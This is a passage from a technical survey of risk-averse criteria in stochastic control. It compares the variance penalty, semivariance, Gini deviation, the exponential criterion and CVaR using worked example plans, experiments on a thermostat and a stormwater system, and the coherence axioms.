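In 1969, the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used a similar failure to attack every criterion that depends only on mean and variance. Suppose someone claims to be indifferent between two combinations of mean and standard deviation that differ in both numbers. Borch showed how to construct two gambles with those means and standard deviations that have the same probabilities and differ in only one of their two outcomes, so nobody who prefers lower costs can be indifferent between them. Plans B and C are such a pair. Both cost 10 with probability 80%, and in the remaining 20% of cases B costs 10 and C costs nothing. The criterion gives them the same score at λ = 1/8. Borch concluded that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

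Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong, and side with David Baron's 1977 reply. Borch's construction shows that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between all pairs of gambles with the given means and variances, but a mean-variance ranking might still make sense for a narrower class of gambles. As a practical remedy, Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed discarding every dominated plan before looking at variances. Among the five plans, this removes B, and the planner then keeps C for every λ above 1/30. But it still never takes D, and for λ above 1/16 it would still rate C as better if C's free outcome cost something.

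Johnstone and Lindley raise another objection, based on what they call Buridan's axiom. It states that someone who is indifferent between two plans should not mind if a coin toss decides between them. At λ = 1/8, B and C both score 10. Tossing a fair coin between them gives an expected cost of 9 and a variance of 9, for a score of 10.125, which is worse than either plan because the difference between the two means adds to the variance. Besides lacking monotonicity, the criterion therefore violates the independence axiom of expected utility.

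### Conditions that justify the penalty

These objections are much weaker for some distributions and preferences. If every plan has a Gaussian cost, for example, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution, and Borch's gambles cannot arise. Minimizing the exponential criterion is then equivalent to minimizing E[Z] + λ·Var[Z] for a suitable λ. But costs in control are often not Gaussian. In the one-step problem, Gaussian noise produces a skewed cost because Z contains w². A choice that depends on a random event also produces a mixture of Gaussians, which is generally not Gaussian. Baron answered this point for investors, who can hold a weighted portfolio instead of gambling on one asset or another, and who will prefer the portfolio if they are risk-averse. A driverless car does not have this option because it must take a single route.

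Another defence assumes a quadratic utility. The variance is the smallest value of E[(Z − m)²] over all numbers m, so a plan that minimizes E[Z] + λ·Var[Z] also minimizes, for some m, the expectation of

Z + λ(Z − m)²

This is an ordinary expected utility with its sign reversed, and quadratic functions are the only ones whose expectation depends only on the mean and variance for every distribution. However, the curve turns at m − 1/(2λ), and below that point lower costs count as worse. Johnstone and Lindley stress that the planner has to exclude every plan with any possible outcome below this point, not just those whose mean lies below it. The excluded plans are the ones with the largest possible savings.

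The defence based on small risks is more useful to engineers because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Near the mean, a quadratic approximates any smooth function that measures how bad a cost is. The variance penalty then ranks plans nearly as the function itself does, with λ equal to half the ratio of the function's curvature to its slope. Monotonicity also holds if no outcome lies more than 1/(2λ) below its plan's mean. Feys (2026), in *Avellaneda—Stoikov and Cartea—Jaimungal as One Framework*, gives an example from market making, where a trader quotes prices to buyers and sellers and accumulates unwanted inventory. In a common model, the trader incurs a penalty of φ times the square of the inventory at each moment. Feys derives this penalty as the second-order approximation of the exponential criterion and finds that φ must equal γσ²/2, where γ measures risk aversion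 and σ is the volatility of the price. Such approximations help little with plan A, whose rare cost is the reason for being risk-averse.

Pomatto and colleagues defend the variance penalty without assuming Gaussian costs or small risks. Stated for costs, their requirements are that the score of a cost known with certainty equals that cost, that spreading out a distribution without changing its mean never improves the score, and that the scores of independent risks add up. Only E[Z] + λ·Var[Z], with λ at least zero, meets all three requirements for every distribution with finite moments. An operator who adds up the scores of independent risks and dislikes spread must therefore penalize variance. But by the theorem in the previous section, λ must be zero if the score is also monotone. Unless the costs are bounded, the designer has to give up additivity, monotonicity or the dislike of spread.

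### Penalizing only the bad deviations

An obvious repair is to count only deviations above the mean. The semivariance is the average of their squares:

E[ max(Z − E[Z], 0)² ]

The semivariance is 192 for plan A and 3.9 for plan D, so it distinguishes a bad surprise from a good one. A planner that penalizes it chooses D for any λ up to about 1.02, but for larger λ it chooses B, which costs more than D in every case. Monotonicity fails again because the semivariance still depends on the mean. D's large gain lowers the mean to 6, so its usual cost of 8 counts as a bad deviation.

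Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, show that the flaw persists over several steps. For any λ, however small, they construct a system in which the optimal policy under a semivariance penalty wastes gains after a good start. They then test two alternatives:

- The mean absolute deviation, E|Z − E[Z]|, avoids the problem if λ is at most 1/2. For every larger λ there is a system in which the problem returns. An optimal policy may also have to choose its actions partly at random.
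- A penalty on costs above a fixed threshold avoids the problem for any λ, because the threshold does not move with the plan. It amounts to changing the cost function and minimizing expected cost, although the planner has to keep track of the cost accumulated so far.

The mean absolute deviation is 3.92 for both A and D, so it can't distinguish them. Counting only the bad deviations doesn't help, because the deviations above and below the mean always balance, so this only halves the measure. The square root of the semivariance works better on the five plans. With a weight of 1, A scores 19.9 and D scores 8.0, and the criterion is monotone for any weight up to 1. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) studies a broad family of these "mean-semideviation" criteria and gives methods for minimizing them from samples.

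### Monotone mean-variance preferences

*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) keeps the variance penalty where it is monotone and replaces it elsewhere with the closest monotone criterion. Applied to costs, this means the planner raises any cost below a certain floor to that floor before computing the mean and variance. The floor is 1/(2λ) below the mean of the adjusted costs.

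For plan D at λ = 0.05, the floor is about −2.2. The planner treats the gain of 92 as a gain of 2.2, so D's score falls from 15.8 to 7.9, the best score of the five plans. Plan A's score does not change, because its low cost is only 2 below its mean. With this criterion, the planner chooses E for λ up to about 0.023 and D for every larger λ.

However, savings below the floor do not improve a plan's score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, illustrate this with an example that Maccheroni and colleagues had used against the ordinary criterion. Restated as costs, one plan costs 4, 3, 2 or 1 with equal probability, and the other costs 4, 3, 2 or 0 in the same cases. With the ordinary variance penalty at λ = 1, the first plan has the lower score, 3.75 against 4.44, and is preferred. The monotone version raises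 every cost below 2.5 to 2.5, which makes the plans identical, so the planner may still choose the more expensive one. Wang and colleagues add a parameter ζ, between 0 and 1, that sets the minimum value of a saving. Every saving then lowers the score by at least ζ times its expected size, so the second plan is preferred.

In their single-period portfolio problems, the ordinary, monotone and strictly monotone criteria lead to very different investments. In continuous time, all three lead to the same strategy under certain conditions.

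### Gini deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, are more concerned with learning. Their planner has no formula for the distribution of Z and improves its policy from simulated trajectories. The variance contains the squared total of each trajectory, so a few large totals can dominate the estimated direction of improvement. Rescaling the costs is no solution, because it changes the balance between mean and variance and hence the best policy. They propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the expected distance between two independent draws of the total cost:

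½·E|Z₁ − Z₂|

The Gini deviation is proportional to the scale of the costs. The new criterion, E[Z] plus λ times the Gini deviation, is a weighted average of the costs, with weights that rise steadily from 1 − λ for the lowest cost to 1 + λ for the highest. It is therefore monotone for λ up to 1, but in that range no outcome counts more than twice its probability. Plan A scores at most 7.96 for these values of λ, so the planner always prefers it to a guaranteed cost of 10. A and D also have the same Gini deviation, 1.96.

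Luo and colleagues compared their method with four existing ones. Three of these penalize the variance of the total cost, and the fourth penalizes the variance per step. In a maze, every move costs 1 except on one square, where the cost is 15, 1 or −13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The shortest route to the goal crosses this square, and a slightly longer one avoids it. When the researchers doubled the gain for reaching the goal from 20 to 40, the variance of the safe route stayed at zero, but the three methods that penalize total variance performed worse. The method that penalizes variance per step found the safe route with a gain of 20 but not with 40. Its penalty includes λ times the square of each step's cost, so even with λ = 0.1 a gain of 20 adds a penalty of 40, which makes reaching the goal a net loss.

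In a simulated moon landing, landings on the right-hand side received additional large random rewards with a mean of zero. None of the four variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed on the left more often. In three simulated robot tasks with a noisy region, it earned more than the methods that penalize total variance and spent less time in that region. The method that penalizes variance per step also learned to avoid the noise in these tasks, but it failed in two others where the noise faded as the robot moved forward. In those two, only the Gini method clearly tended to move forward.

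These results are evidence that the Gini deviation is easier to learn from, although each update requires simulating many trajectories. They provide little evidence about whether it is a better measure of risk. The added noise was symmetric in every task, so no experiment tested how the planner treats a rare disaster compared with an equally rare windfall.

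## The exponential criterion and its link to variance

The exponential criterion responds to spread without the variance penalty's lack of monotonicity. It scores a plan by

(2/θ)·log E[exp(θZ/2)], with θ > 0

The planner applies an exponential function to every possible cost, averages the results and converts the average back into units of cost with a logarithm. The score is the guaranteed cost that the planner would rank equal to the plan. A larger θ means more risk aversion. Like λ, θ depends on the unit of cost. Many papers leave out the 2s, which halves θ, and Smith and Chapman make θ negative for risk aversion.

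Expanding the score in powers of θ gives

E[Z] + (θ/4)·Var[Z] + (θ²/24)·E[(Z − E[Z])³] + …

For small θ, the criterion is therefore close to a variance penalty with λ = θ/4. If Z is Gaussian, every term after the variance is zero, so the match is exact. *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) notes that the score of any uncertain cost rises with θ, from the expected cost as θ approaches zero to the largest possible cost as θ grows without limit.

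The values of θ in this table are four times the values of λ used for the variance penalty.

| Plan | Expected cost | Score, θ = 0.04 | Score, θ = 0.2 | Score, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10.01 | 64.9 | 94.2 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8.15 | 8.65 | 9.45 |
| D | 6 | 7.13 | 7.80 | 7.95 |
| E | 6 | 6.97 | 17.0 | 36.5 |

The planner chooses E for θ up to about 0.048 and D for every larger θ. Plans A and D have the same mean and variance, but the third term is positive for A because of its rare loss and negative for D because of its rare gain. The small-θ approximation is already poor for plan A at θ = 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the variance penalty gives A a score of 7.96, well below B's, while the exponential criterion puts A slightly above B.

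### Why the criterion is monotone

The exponential function and the logarithm are both increasing, so raising any possible cost raises the score. If an outcome has probability p and cost z, raising its cost by a small amount ε changes the plan's score S by approximately

pε·exp(θ(z − S)/2)

With a variance penalty, the corresponding factor was 1 + 2λ(z − E[Z]), which is the linear approximation to the exponential factor when λ = θ/4 and θ is small. The linear factor becomes negative for costs far below the mean, where the variance penalty starts to reward higher costs, whereas the exponential factor is always positive.

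At θ = 0.2, however, doubling plan D's rare gain would lower its score by less than 0.0001. Although the planner never discards a large gain, it will give up almost nothing to increase it.

### Dynamic programming on the physical state

Over several steps, the criterion has a computational advantage because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(θZ/2) = exp(θc₀/2) · exp(θc₁/2) · … · exp(θc_N/2)

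By time t, the costs already incurred amount to a fixed positive factor. It multiplies the expected exponential of every continuation, so it doesn't change which is best. Improving the continuation from any one next state also improves the overall average. The planner can therefore work backwards as it does for expected cost:

V_t(x) = min over u of { c_t(x, u) + (2/θ)·log E[exp(θV_{t+1}(f(x, u, w))/2)] }

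Howard and Matheson used this recursion in 1972 for systems with finitely many states. *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* (2021) treats continuous states, nonlinear dynamics and costs that need not be quadratic.

No other risk-averse criterion has quite this advantage. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, consider criteria that vary continuously with the distribution of the total, over a finite horizon and without discounting. They prove that backward recursion on the physical state is always exact only for the expectation, the exponential criterion and criteria that rank plans in the same way as one of these. Their proof rests on two requirements:

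- The best continuation from one next state must not depend on what would have happened in another. This is the independence axiom again, and with continuity it implies that the criterion ranks plans by an expected utility.
- Adding the same certain cost to two plans must not reverse their order, because otherwise the planner would need to know the cost accumulated so far. Among utilities, only linear and exponential ones satisfy this.

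The second requirement is also a limitation. An operator who goes bankrupt at a total cost of 100 should probably behave differently after spending 90 than after spending 10. No value of θ produces this behavior, because the planner ignores what it has already spent.

Discounting, which gives later costs less weight, complicates the recursion. If each step's weight is a fraction β of the previous step's, the costs from time t onwards are scaled by βᵗ. This has the same effect as replacing θ with θβᵗ, so the planner becomes less risk-averse over time. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy may therefore have to change over time even when the system and its costs do not.

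### The one-step problem and breakdown

*Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The best action is still a linear function of the state, but it depends on the noise covariance, so ordinary certainty equivalence fails.

The one-step problem, x₁ = x₀ + u + w with Z = u² + x₁², is the simplest case. If w is Gaussian with variance σ² and θσ² is below 1, the score is

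u² + (x₀ + u)²/(1 − θσ²) − (1/θ)·log(1 − θσ²)

The last term does not depend on the action. The criterion therefore has the same effect as multiplying the squared remaining distance by 1/(1 − θσ²), and the best push is

u = −x₀/(2 − θσ²)

As with the variance penalty, more risk aversion makes the push more forceful. The following table compares the two criteria for x₀ = 10.

| θσ² | Exponential criterion | Variance penalty, λ = θ/4 |
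|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −6.67 | −6 |
| 0.9 | −9.09 | −6.55 |
| 1 | infinite score for every action | −6.67 |

The two criteria differ because the cost is not Gaussian, even though the noise is.

When θσ² is at least 1, the exponential criterion is infinite for every action. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−w²/(2σ²)), while exp(θZ/2) contains the factor exp(θw²/2). The growth of this factor cancels or outweighs the decay of the density, so the average diverges. Actions cannot prevent this because they do not change the coefficient of w² in the cost. Moehle (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, calls this "neurotic breakdown".

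Whether the score becomes infinite depends on the tails of the noise. With bounded noise, the one-step score is finite for every θ. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and the same quadratic cost, the score is infinite for every θ above zero. The criterion is then useless, but the predictive-variance constraint of Tsiamis and colleagues still works.

Over a longer horizon, breakdown also depends on whether the planner accounts for feedback. In the two-step problem with cost u₀² + u₁² + x₂², the recursion gives u₀ = −x₀/(3 − 2θσ²) and u₁ = −x₁/(2 − θσ²), and breaks down at θσ² = 1. If the planner instead fixes both pushes in advance, the accumulated noise has variance 2σ² and the criterion becomes infinite at θσ² = 1/2. The criterion can therefore be infinite for every open-loop plan even when it is finite for some feedback policy.

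### The link to worst-case control

Jacobson also showed that his controller solves a deterministic game. In the one-step problem, the planner chooses u, and an adversary then chooses w to maximize

u² + (x₀ + u + w)² − w²/(θσ²)

The last term penalizes the adversary for an implausibly large disturbance. Its best choice is w = (x₀ + u)·θσ²/(1 − θσ²), which leaves the planner with the same function of u to minimize as before, apart from the constant. From x₀ = 10 with θσ² = 0.5, the planner pushes by −6.67 and the adversary pushes back by 3.33. Once θσ² exceeds 1, the penalty grows more slowly than the damage from large disturbances, so the adversary can make the total as large as it likes.

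The game connects the criterion to H-infinity control, a form of worst-case control that limits the damage from a disturbance relative to its energy, the sum of its squares. If the one-step system starts at its target, the best action is zero and the cost is w², so the ratio of damage to energy is 1. No controller can guarantee a smaller ratio. The charge in the game corresponds to guaranteeing a ratio of 1/(θσ²), so breakdown occurs when this ratio falls below 1. For linear systems over an infinite horizon, Smith and Chapman report that the exponential controller is equivalent to the minimum entropy H-infinity controller.

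Whittle (1981) generalized Jacobson's work and showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence holds, in which the planner replaces the noise with the adversary's choice instead of the noise's mean. When the planner can't measure the state exactly, it can still separate estimation from control by using a version of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems.

A more general version of the game works for any cost distribution. The adversary changes the probabilities instead of choosing a disturbance, and incurs a penalty of 2/θ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the new distribution departs from the original. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) attributes the connection to the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For plan E at θ = 0.2, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 5% to 74%. This raises the expected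 cost to 33.67, and subtracting the penalty of 16.64 gives the score of 17.03. The parameter θ can therefore be read as a limit on how much the planner trusts its model, as well as a measure of its dislike of large costs.

### Experiments with a thermostat and a stormwater system

Engineers have long applied the criterion to missile guidance, inventory control, vehicle suspensions and satellites. Yet *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) stated that the criterion's practical applications had "proven to be problematic". Smith and Chapman tested whether increasing θ lowers the variance and raises the mean, as the small-θ approximation suggests. They computed policies by dynamic programming on a grid for two simulated systems, then ran each policy ten million times from each of several starting states.

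The first system is a room whose temperature should stay between 20 and 21 °C for an hour. A controller adjusts the power every five minutes, and the random disturbances are skewed towards large increases in temperature. The cost of each step is the distance in degrees from the nearest limit, with a negative sign inside the range.

The results depended on the starting temperature:

- From 19.8 and 20 °C, increasing θ to 60 reduced the variance and raised the mean, as expected.
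- From 20.5 and 21 °C, this trade-off held only up to a θ of about 2.5, and from 21.2 °C up to about 3. Even there it was too small to matter in practice. Larger values raised both the mean and the variance.

The second system is two stormwater tanks connected by a pump, modeled over a four-hour storm with random runoff. When the water is high enough, the tanks discharge into a combined sewer, which also carries untreated wastewater and can overflow into rivers. The cost is the volume discharged into the sewer, in hundreds of cubic feet. Smith and Chapman varied θ up to 2, beyond which their calculations became numerically unstable.

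When both tanks started at 2 feet or both at 2.3 feet, the mean and variance changed negligibly with θ and showed no consistent trade-off. With the tanks at 2 and 5 feet, both increased with θ. With the tanks at 2 and 5.5 feet, there was a trade-off for small θ, but both the mean and variance rose between θ = 1 and θ = 2. With the tanks at 3 and 4 feet, the trade-off appeared over only some ranges of θ.

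A larger θ can raise both the mean and the variance because the higher-order terms of the expansion dominate, and these depend mostly on the largest costs. For example, a coin toss between costs of 0 and 60 has a much higher mean than plan A (30 against 6) and a much higher variance (900 against 196), but its worst cost is lower. At θ = 0.2 the coin toss scores 53.1 against A's 64.9, so the planner prefers it. Someone whose dislike of costs really is exponential would have no reason to object to this choice. The experiments are evidence against treating θ as a weight on variance, particularly since the range in which that interpretation works is not known in advance and varies with the starting state.

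Smith and Chapman did find a consistent trade-off up to θ = 60 when they modelled the same room with a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and the classical linear controller. The approximation may therefore look more dependable in textbook problems than it is elsewhere.

They also computed policies that minimize conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. This required an extra state variable to track the accumulated cost, which made the grids far larger.

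| System | Exponential: grid points | Exponential: time | CVaR: grid points | CVaR: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 51 | 2 minutes | 51 × 67 | 25 minutes |
| Stormwater | 3,976 | 10 minutes | 3,976 × 491 | 136 hours |

The thermostat runs used 4 processor cores and the stormwater runs used 30. Smith and Chapman made little effort to optimize the code, so the exact times matter less than the ratios, which are about 12 and 800.

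The CVaR policies behaved more predictably. As α fell, the value-at-risk (the cost exceeded with probability α) rose, and the expected excess above it fell. Smith and Chapman concede that this is not surprising, because the same happens for any fixed distribution as α falls. They still think CVaR suits stormwater better, because regulations already refer to events such as the 100-year storm and the criterion keeps water volumes in physical units. They consider the exponential criterion more natural for comfort in buildings, but admit that their thermostat results cast doubt on how well it controls variance there.

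### Use in model predictive control

A grid becomes impractical for systems with many state variables, so planners that run in real time need approximations. For nonlinear systems, a common choice is the iterative linear-exponential-quadratic method. It starts from a candidate action sequence and approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around the resulting trajectory. It then solves this simpler problem, moves the sequence towards the solution and repeats the process.

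In *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019) show that this method minimizes a substitute for the criterion, in which the noise acts through the linearized dynamics. They add a penalty on large changes to the sequence and prove that, with suitable step sizes, the substitute decreases at every iteration. In simulations where a pendulum and a two-jointed robot arm received a sudden kick, the risk-averse plans had lower costs after the kick than the risk-neutral ones, although changing the degree of risk aversion made no significant difference for the arm.

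Path integral control instead estimates actions from simulated noisy trajectories, weighting each by an exponential of its cost. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies it to a class of risk-sensitive problems where the cost is quadratic in the action and both the action and the noise enter the dynamics linearly.

Moehle proposes a method for linear systems with convex costs, which can include limits on states and actions. At each step, the controller searches for a disturbance sequence that is both damaging and plausible, plans as if that sequence were certain, and takes the first action. To find the sequence, it repeatedly solves the deterministic planning problem for its current guess, calculates from the solution how much each extra unit of disturbance would add to the cost, and uses these values to revise the guess. The search is not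 guaranteed to find the worst sequence.

For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the method gives the optimal action as long as the criterion is finite. But it plans as if the disturbance were known before acting, which makes the problem easier than the real one and can hide breakdown. In the one-step problem, every action has an infinite score when θσ² is between 1 and 2, yet the method still returns −x₀/(2 − θσ²). With x₀ = 10 and θσ² = 1.5, this action is −20, which pushes the state far past the target. A designer should therefore check for breakdown separately.

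Moehle tested the method on a 5 kWh battery that helps supply a building with solar panels and uncertain demand. Grid power cost 15 cents per kWh at night and 40 cents in the afternoon and early evening. The risk-neutral controller planned to finish charging with the afternoon's solar power, while the risk-averse controller's plan assumed no solar surplus and filled the battery in the morning. In simulation, the risk-averse controller had fewer very expensive outcomes and about the same average cost. It could match the average because the risk-neutral controller ignored the noise when planning, which does not minimize expected cost in this problem. Moehle suspects that the fuller battery avoided purchases at the highest price.

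## Conditional value-at-risk: the average of the worst cases

Few operators could say which value of θ suits them, but many could say what fraction of cases worries them most. Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) both start from such a fraction, α. VaR is the smallest cost that the total exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α = min{ z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

CVaR is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases, and VaR is the cost at which those cases begin. Finance papers often state the level as 1 − α, so their 95% CVaR is the 5% CVaR here.

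### Value-at-risk

Plan A's large cost has a probability of 2%, which is less than α = 0.05, so its VaR at this level is 4. It would still be 4 if the large cost were a million. VaR is also 4 for plan E, 8 for D, and 10 for B and C, so a planner that minimizes VaR at this level picks A or E, the two plans with a rare large loss.

Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimizes VaR chooses the second. The CVaR is 2.67 for the first and about 6.67 billion for the second.

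Roboticists often use VaR in the form of a chance constraint, which requires the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold c to be at most α. This is equivalent to requiring the VaR to be at most c. Majumdar and Pavone consider such constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not for outcomes that vary in severity.

VaR is also hard to optimize. If the probability of plan A's large cost rose from 5% to 5.1%, its VaR would jump from 4 to 104. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that the VaR of an investment portfolio can have many local minima when calculated from a list of scenarios. A method that improves the portfolio in small steps can then stop at a poor local minimum.

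### Three ways to calculate CVaR

The tail average needs some care when outcomes are discrete. For plan A at α = 0.05, the average of the costs above the VaR is 104, which is too high because those costs make up only 2% of cases. The average of the costs at or above the VaR is 6, the plan's expected cost, because no outcome is below 4. The worst 5 cases in 100 are two that cost 104 and three that cost 4:

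(2 × 104 + 3 × 4)/5 = 44

This calculation assigns part of the probability of a cost of 4 to the tail and leaves the rest outside. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls this splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR. An equivalent definition, which explains the alternative name "average value-at-risk", averages the VaR over all levels up to α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫₀^α VaR_a da

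Plan A's VaR is 104 for levels below 2% and 4 for levels from 2% to 5%, so its average over the worst 5% is again 44. If the distribution is continuous, there is no atom to split, and CVaR is the expected cost given that the cost exceeds the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous distribution in 1999. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covered discrete distributions because models based on scenarios or samples always produce them.

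The second method, which made CVaR practical to optimize, is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula:

CVaR_α = min over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)]/α }

In one interpretation, an operator sets aside a reserve s before the costs are known, then pays 1/α for every unit by which the cost exceeds the reserve. At α = 0.05, each missing unit costs 20. For plan A, the total is 120 with no reserve, 44 with a reserve of 4, and 104 with a reserve of 104. Each unit of reserve up to 4 is certain to be needed, so it saves 20 and costs 1. Each unit above 4 is needed in only 2% of cases, so it saves 0.4 on average and still costs 1. The best reserve is therefore 4, which gives a CVaR of 44.

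In general, a small increase in s changes the total at a rate of 1 − P(Z > s)/α, so for a continuous distribution the minimum lies at the VaR, where P(Z > s) = α. Sometimes more than one reserve gives the minimum. For plan E, every reserve from 4 to 44 gives a total of 44, and the VaR is the lowest of these reserves.

The planner can minimize over the action and s together, without finding the VaR first. This gives the best action, its CVaR and usually its VaR. If the cost is a convex function of the action, the joint problem is convex too, so any local minimum is global. With finitely many scenarios and linear costs, it becomes a linear program.

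The third method, the dual form, uses an adversary who changes the probabilities, as in the game behind the exponential criterion. The changes now carry no penalty, but the adversary may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. CVaR is the highest expected cost that the adversary can reach. At α = 0.05 the limit is a factor of 20, so the adversary raises the probability of plan A's large cost from 2% to 40% and leaves 60% on the cost of 4:

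0.4 × 104 + 0.6 × 4 = 44

The dual form also lets the planner treat CVaR as protection against a model whose probabilities are wrong. It implies a bound that Smith and Chapman use. If costs are never below b, the CVaR is at most b + (E[Z] − b)/α. A planner can minimize this bound by minimizing expected cost with ordinary dynamic programming. With b = 4, the bound equals the CVaR for plan A, but for plan B the bound is 124 and the CVaR is 10.

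### The five plans

| Plan | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.6 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 7.33 | 14 | 44 | 104 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 7.33 | 14 | 44 | 44 |

At α = 1 the tail contains every case, and CVaR equals expected cost. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible cost. For α of at least 0.05, A and E each have a CVaR of 4 + 2/α, while D has a CVaR of 8 for every α up to 0.98. The planner therefore chooses A or E when α is above one half and D when it is below. It never chooses B, which costs more than D in every case, whereas the planner using the variance penalty chose B for large λ.

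### What CVaR neglects

B and C tie at α = 0.05, although C's cost is never higher than B's and is zero in one case out of five. CVaR ignores these zero-cost cases because they lie outside the worst 5%. The criterion is monotone, so it never ranks C below B, but it gives the planner no reason to prefer C. The tie persists for every α up to 0.8. Likewise, plan D would score 8 at α = 0.05 whether its rare gain was 92, zero or a million.

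CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail. Plans A and E tie at α = 0.05 because their worst five cases in 100 cost 220 in total under either plan, although A's worst cost is 104 and E's is 44. Reducing α to 0.02 separates A and E but creates other ties, such as one between A and a plan that costs 204 with probability 1% and 4 otherwise.

Mixing in the mean repairs the neglect outside the tail. The criterion becomes

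(1 − w)·E[Z] + w·CVaR_α[Z]

with w between 0 and 1. At α = 0.05 and w = 1/2, the scores for A to E are 25, 10, 9, 7 and 25. The planner now prefers C to B, because every outcome counts for at least half its probability and any saving therefore lowers the score. Each unit of cost in the tail counts 21 times as much as one outside it. But A and E still tie, since their means are equal as well as their CVaRs.

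To distinguish A from E, the planner can average the CVaRs at several levels. With equal weights on α = 1, 0.05 and 0.02, the scores are 51.3, 10, 9.3, 7.3 and 31.3, and no two plans tie. Such averages are called spectral risk measures. Equivalently, they are weighted averages of the outcomes, sorted from lowest to highest cost, with weights that never decrease. Expected cost plus λ times the Gini deviation is also a spectral risk measure, for λ up to 1. However, the designer has to choose a whole schedule of weights, which is harder to explain to an operator than a single fraction.

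### Gaussian costs and the standard deviation

If the total cost is Gaussian, CVaR reduces to a penalty on the standard deviation:

CVaR_α = E[Z] + k·(standard deviation of Z), with k = φ(z_α)/α

Here z_α is the point that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α, and φ is the height of the Gaussian density there. For α = 0.05, z_α is 1.645 and the density is 0.103, so k is about 2.06. VaR has the same form, with z_α in place of k.

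| α | VaR: standard deviations above the mean | CVaR: standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev use this to show that minimizing the variance, the VaR or the CVaR can give the same portfolio. This happens when losses are Gaussian, α is at most one half, and the investor's required expected return is binding, which fixes the mean. In their example, the investor chooses among large-company shares, government bonds and small-company shares, and requires an expected return of 1.1% a month. The best portfolio has a standard deviation of about 6.2%, so it would lose 11.6% on average in the worst 5% of months.

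Even if costs are not Gaussian, CVaR is still the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation when the costs of all plans have the same shape and differ only in location and scale. It departs from a standard-deviation penalty only when the shape varies between plans, as it does here. Plans A and D both have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 14, so the Gaussian formula would give each a score of 34.9 at α = 0.05, but A's CVaR is 44 and D's is 8. Plan E's CVaR is 4.36 standard deviations above its mean, the maximum for any distribution at this α.

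The one-step problem, x₁ = x₀ + u + w with Z = u² + x₁², shows what a penalty on the standard deviation does to a control action. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and the system ends many standard deviations short of its target. The worst 5% of cases are then those in which the noise pushes it furthest from the target, by 2.06σ on average. Apart from a constant, the score is

u² + (x₀ + u)² + 2 × 2.06σ(x₀ + u)

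and the best push is

u = −x₀/2 − 1.03σ

From x₀ = 10 with σ = 1, CVaR gives a push of −6.03, almost the same as the −6 of the variance penalty with λ = 1/8. From x₀ = 100, the variance penalty gives −60 and CVaR only −51.03. The variance penalty pushes much harder far from the target because the variance of the cost grows with the square of the remaining distance, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance. CVaR has no equivalent of neurotic breakdown, because it is finite whenever the expected cost is.

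Each value of α leads to a different push here. Smith and Chapman find the same in their version of the problem, which starts at the target and has skewed noise. Reducing α moves the best action further from zero, and no action minimizes CVaR at more than one level.

### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of financial risk should have. For costs, they are:

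- Monotonicity: if one plan costs no more than another in every case, its score is no higher.
- Translation: adding a sure cost c to a plan raises its score by c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a non-negative number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the score of two costs borne together is at most the sum of their separate scores.

The established criteria satisfy different combinations of them.

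| Criterion | Monotone | Translation | Homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance penalty | no | yes | no | no |
| Exponential criterion | yes | yes | no | no |
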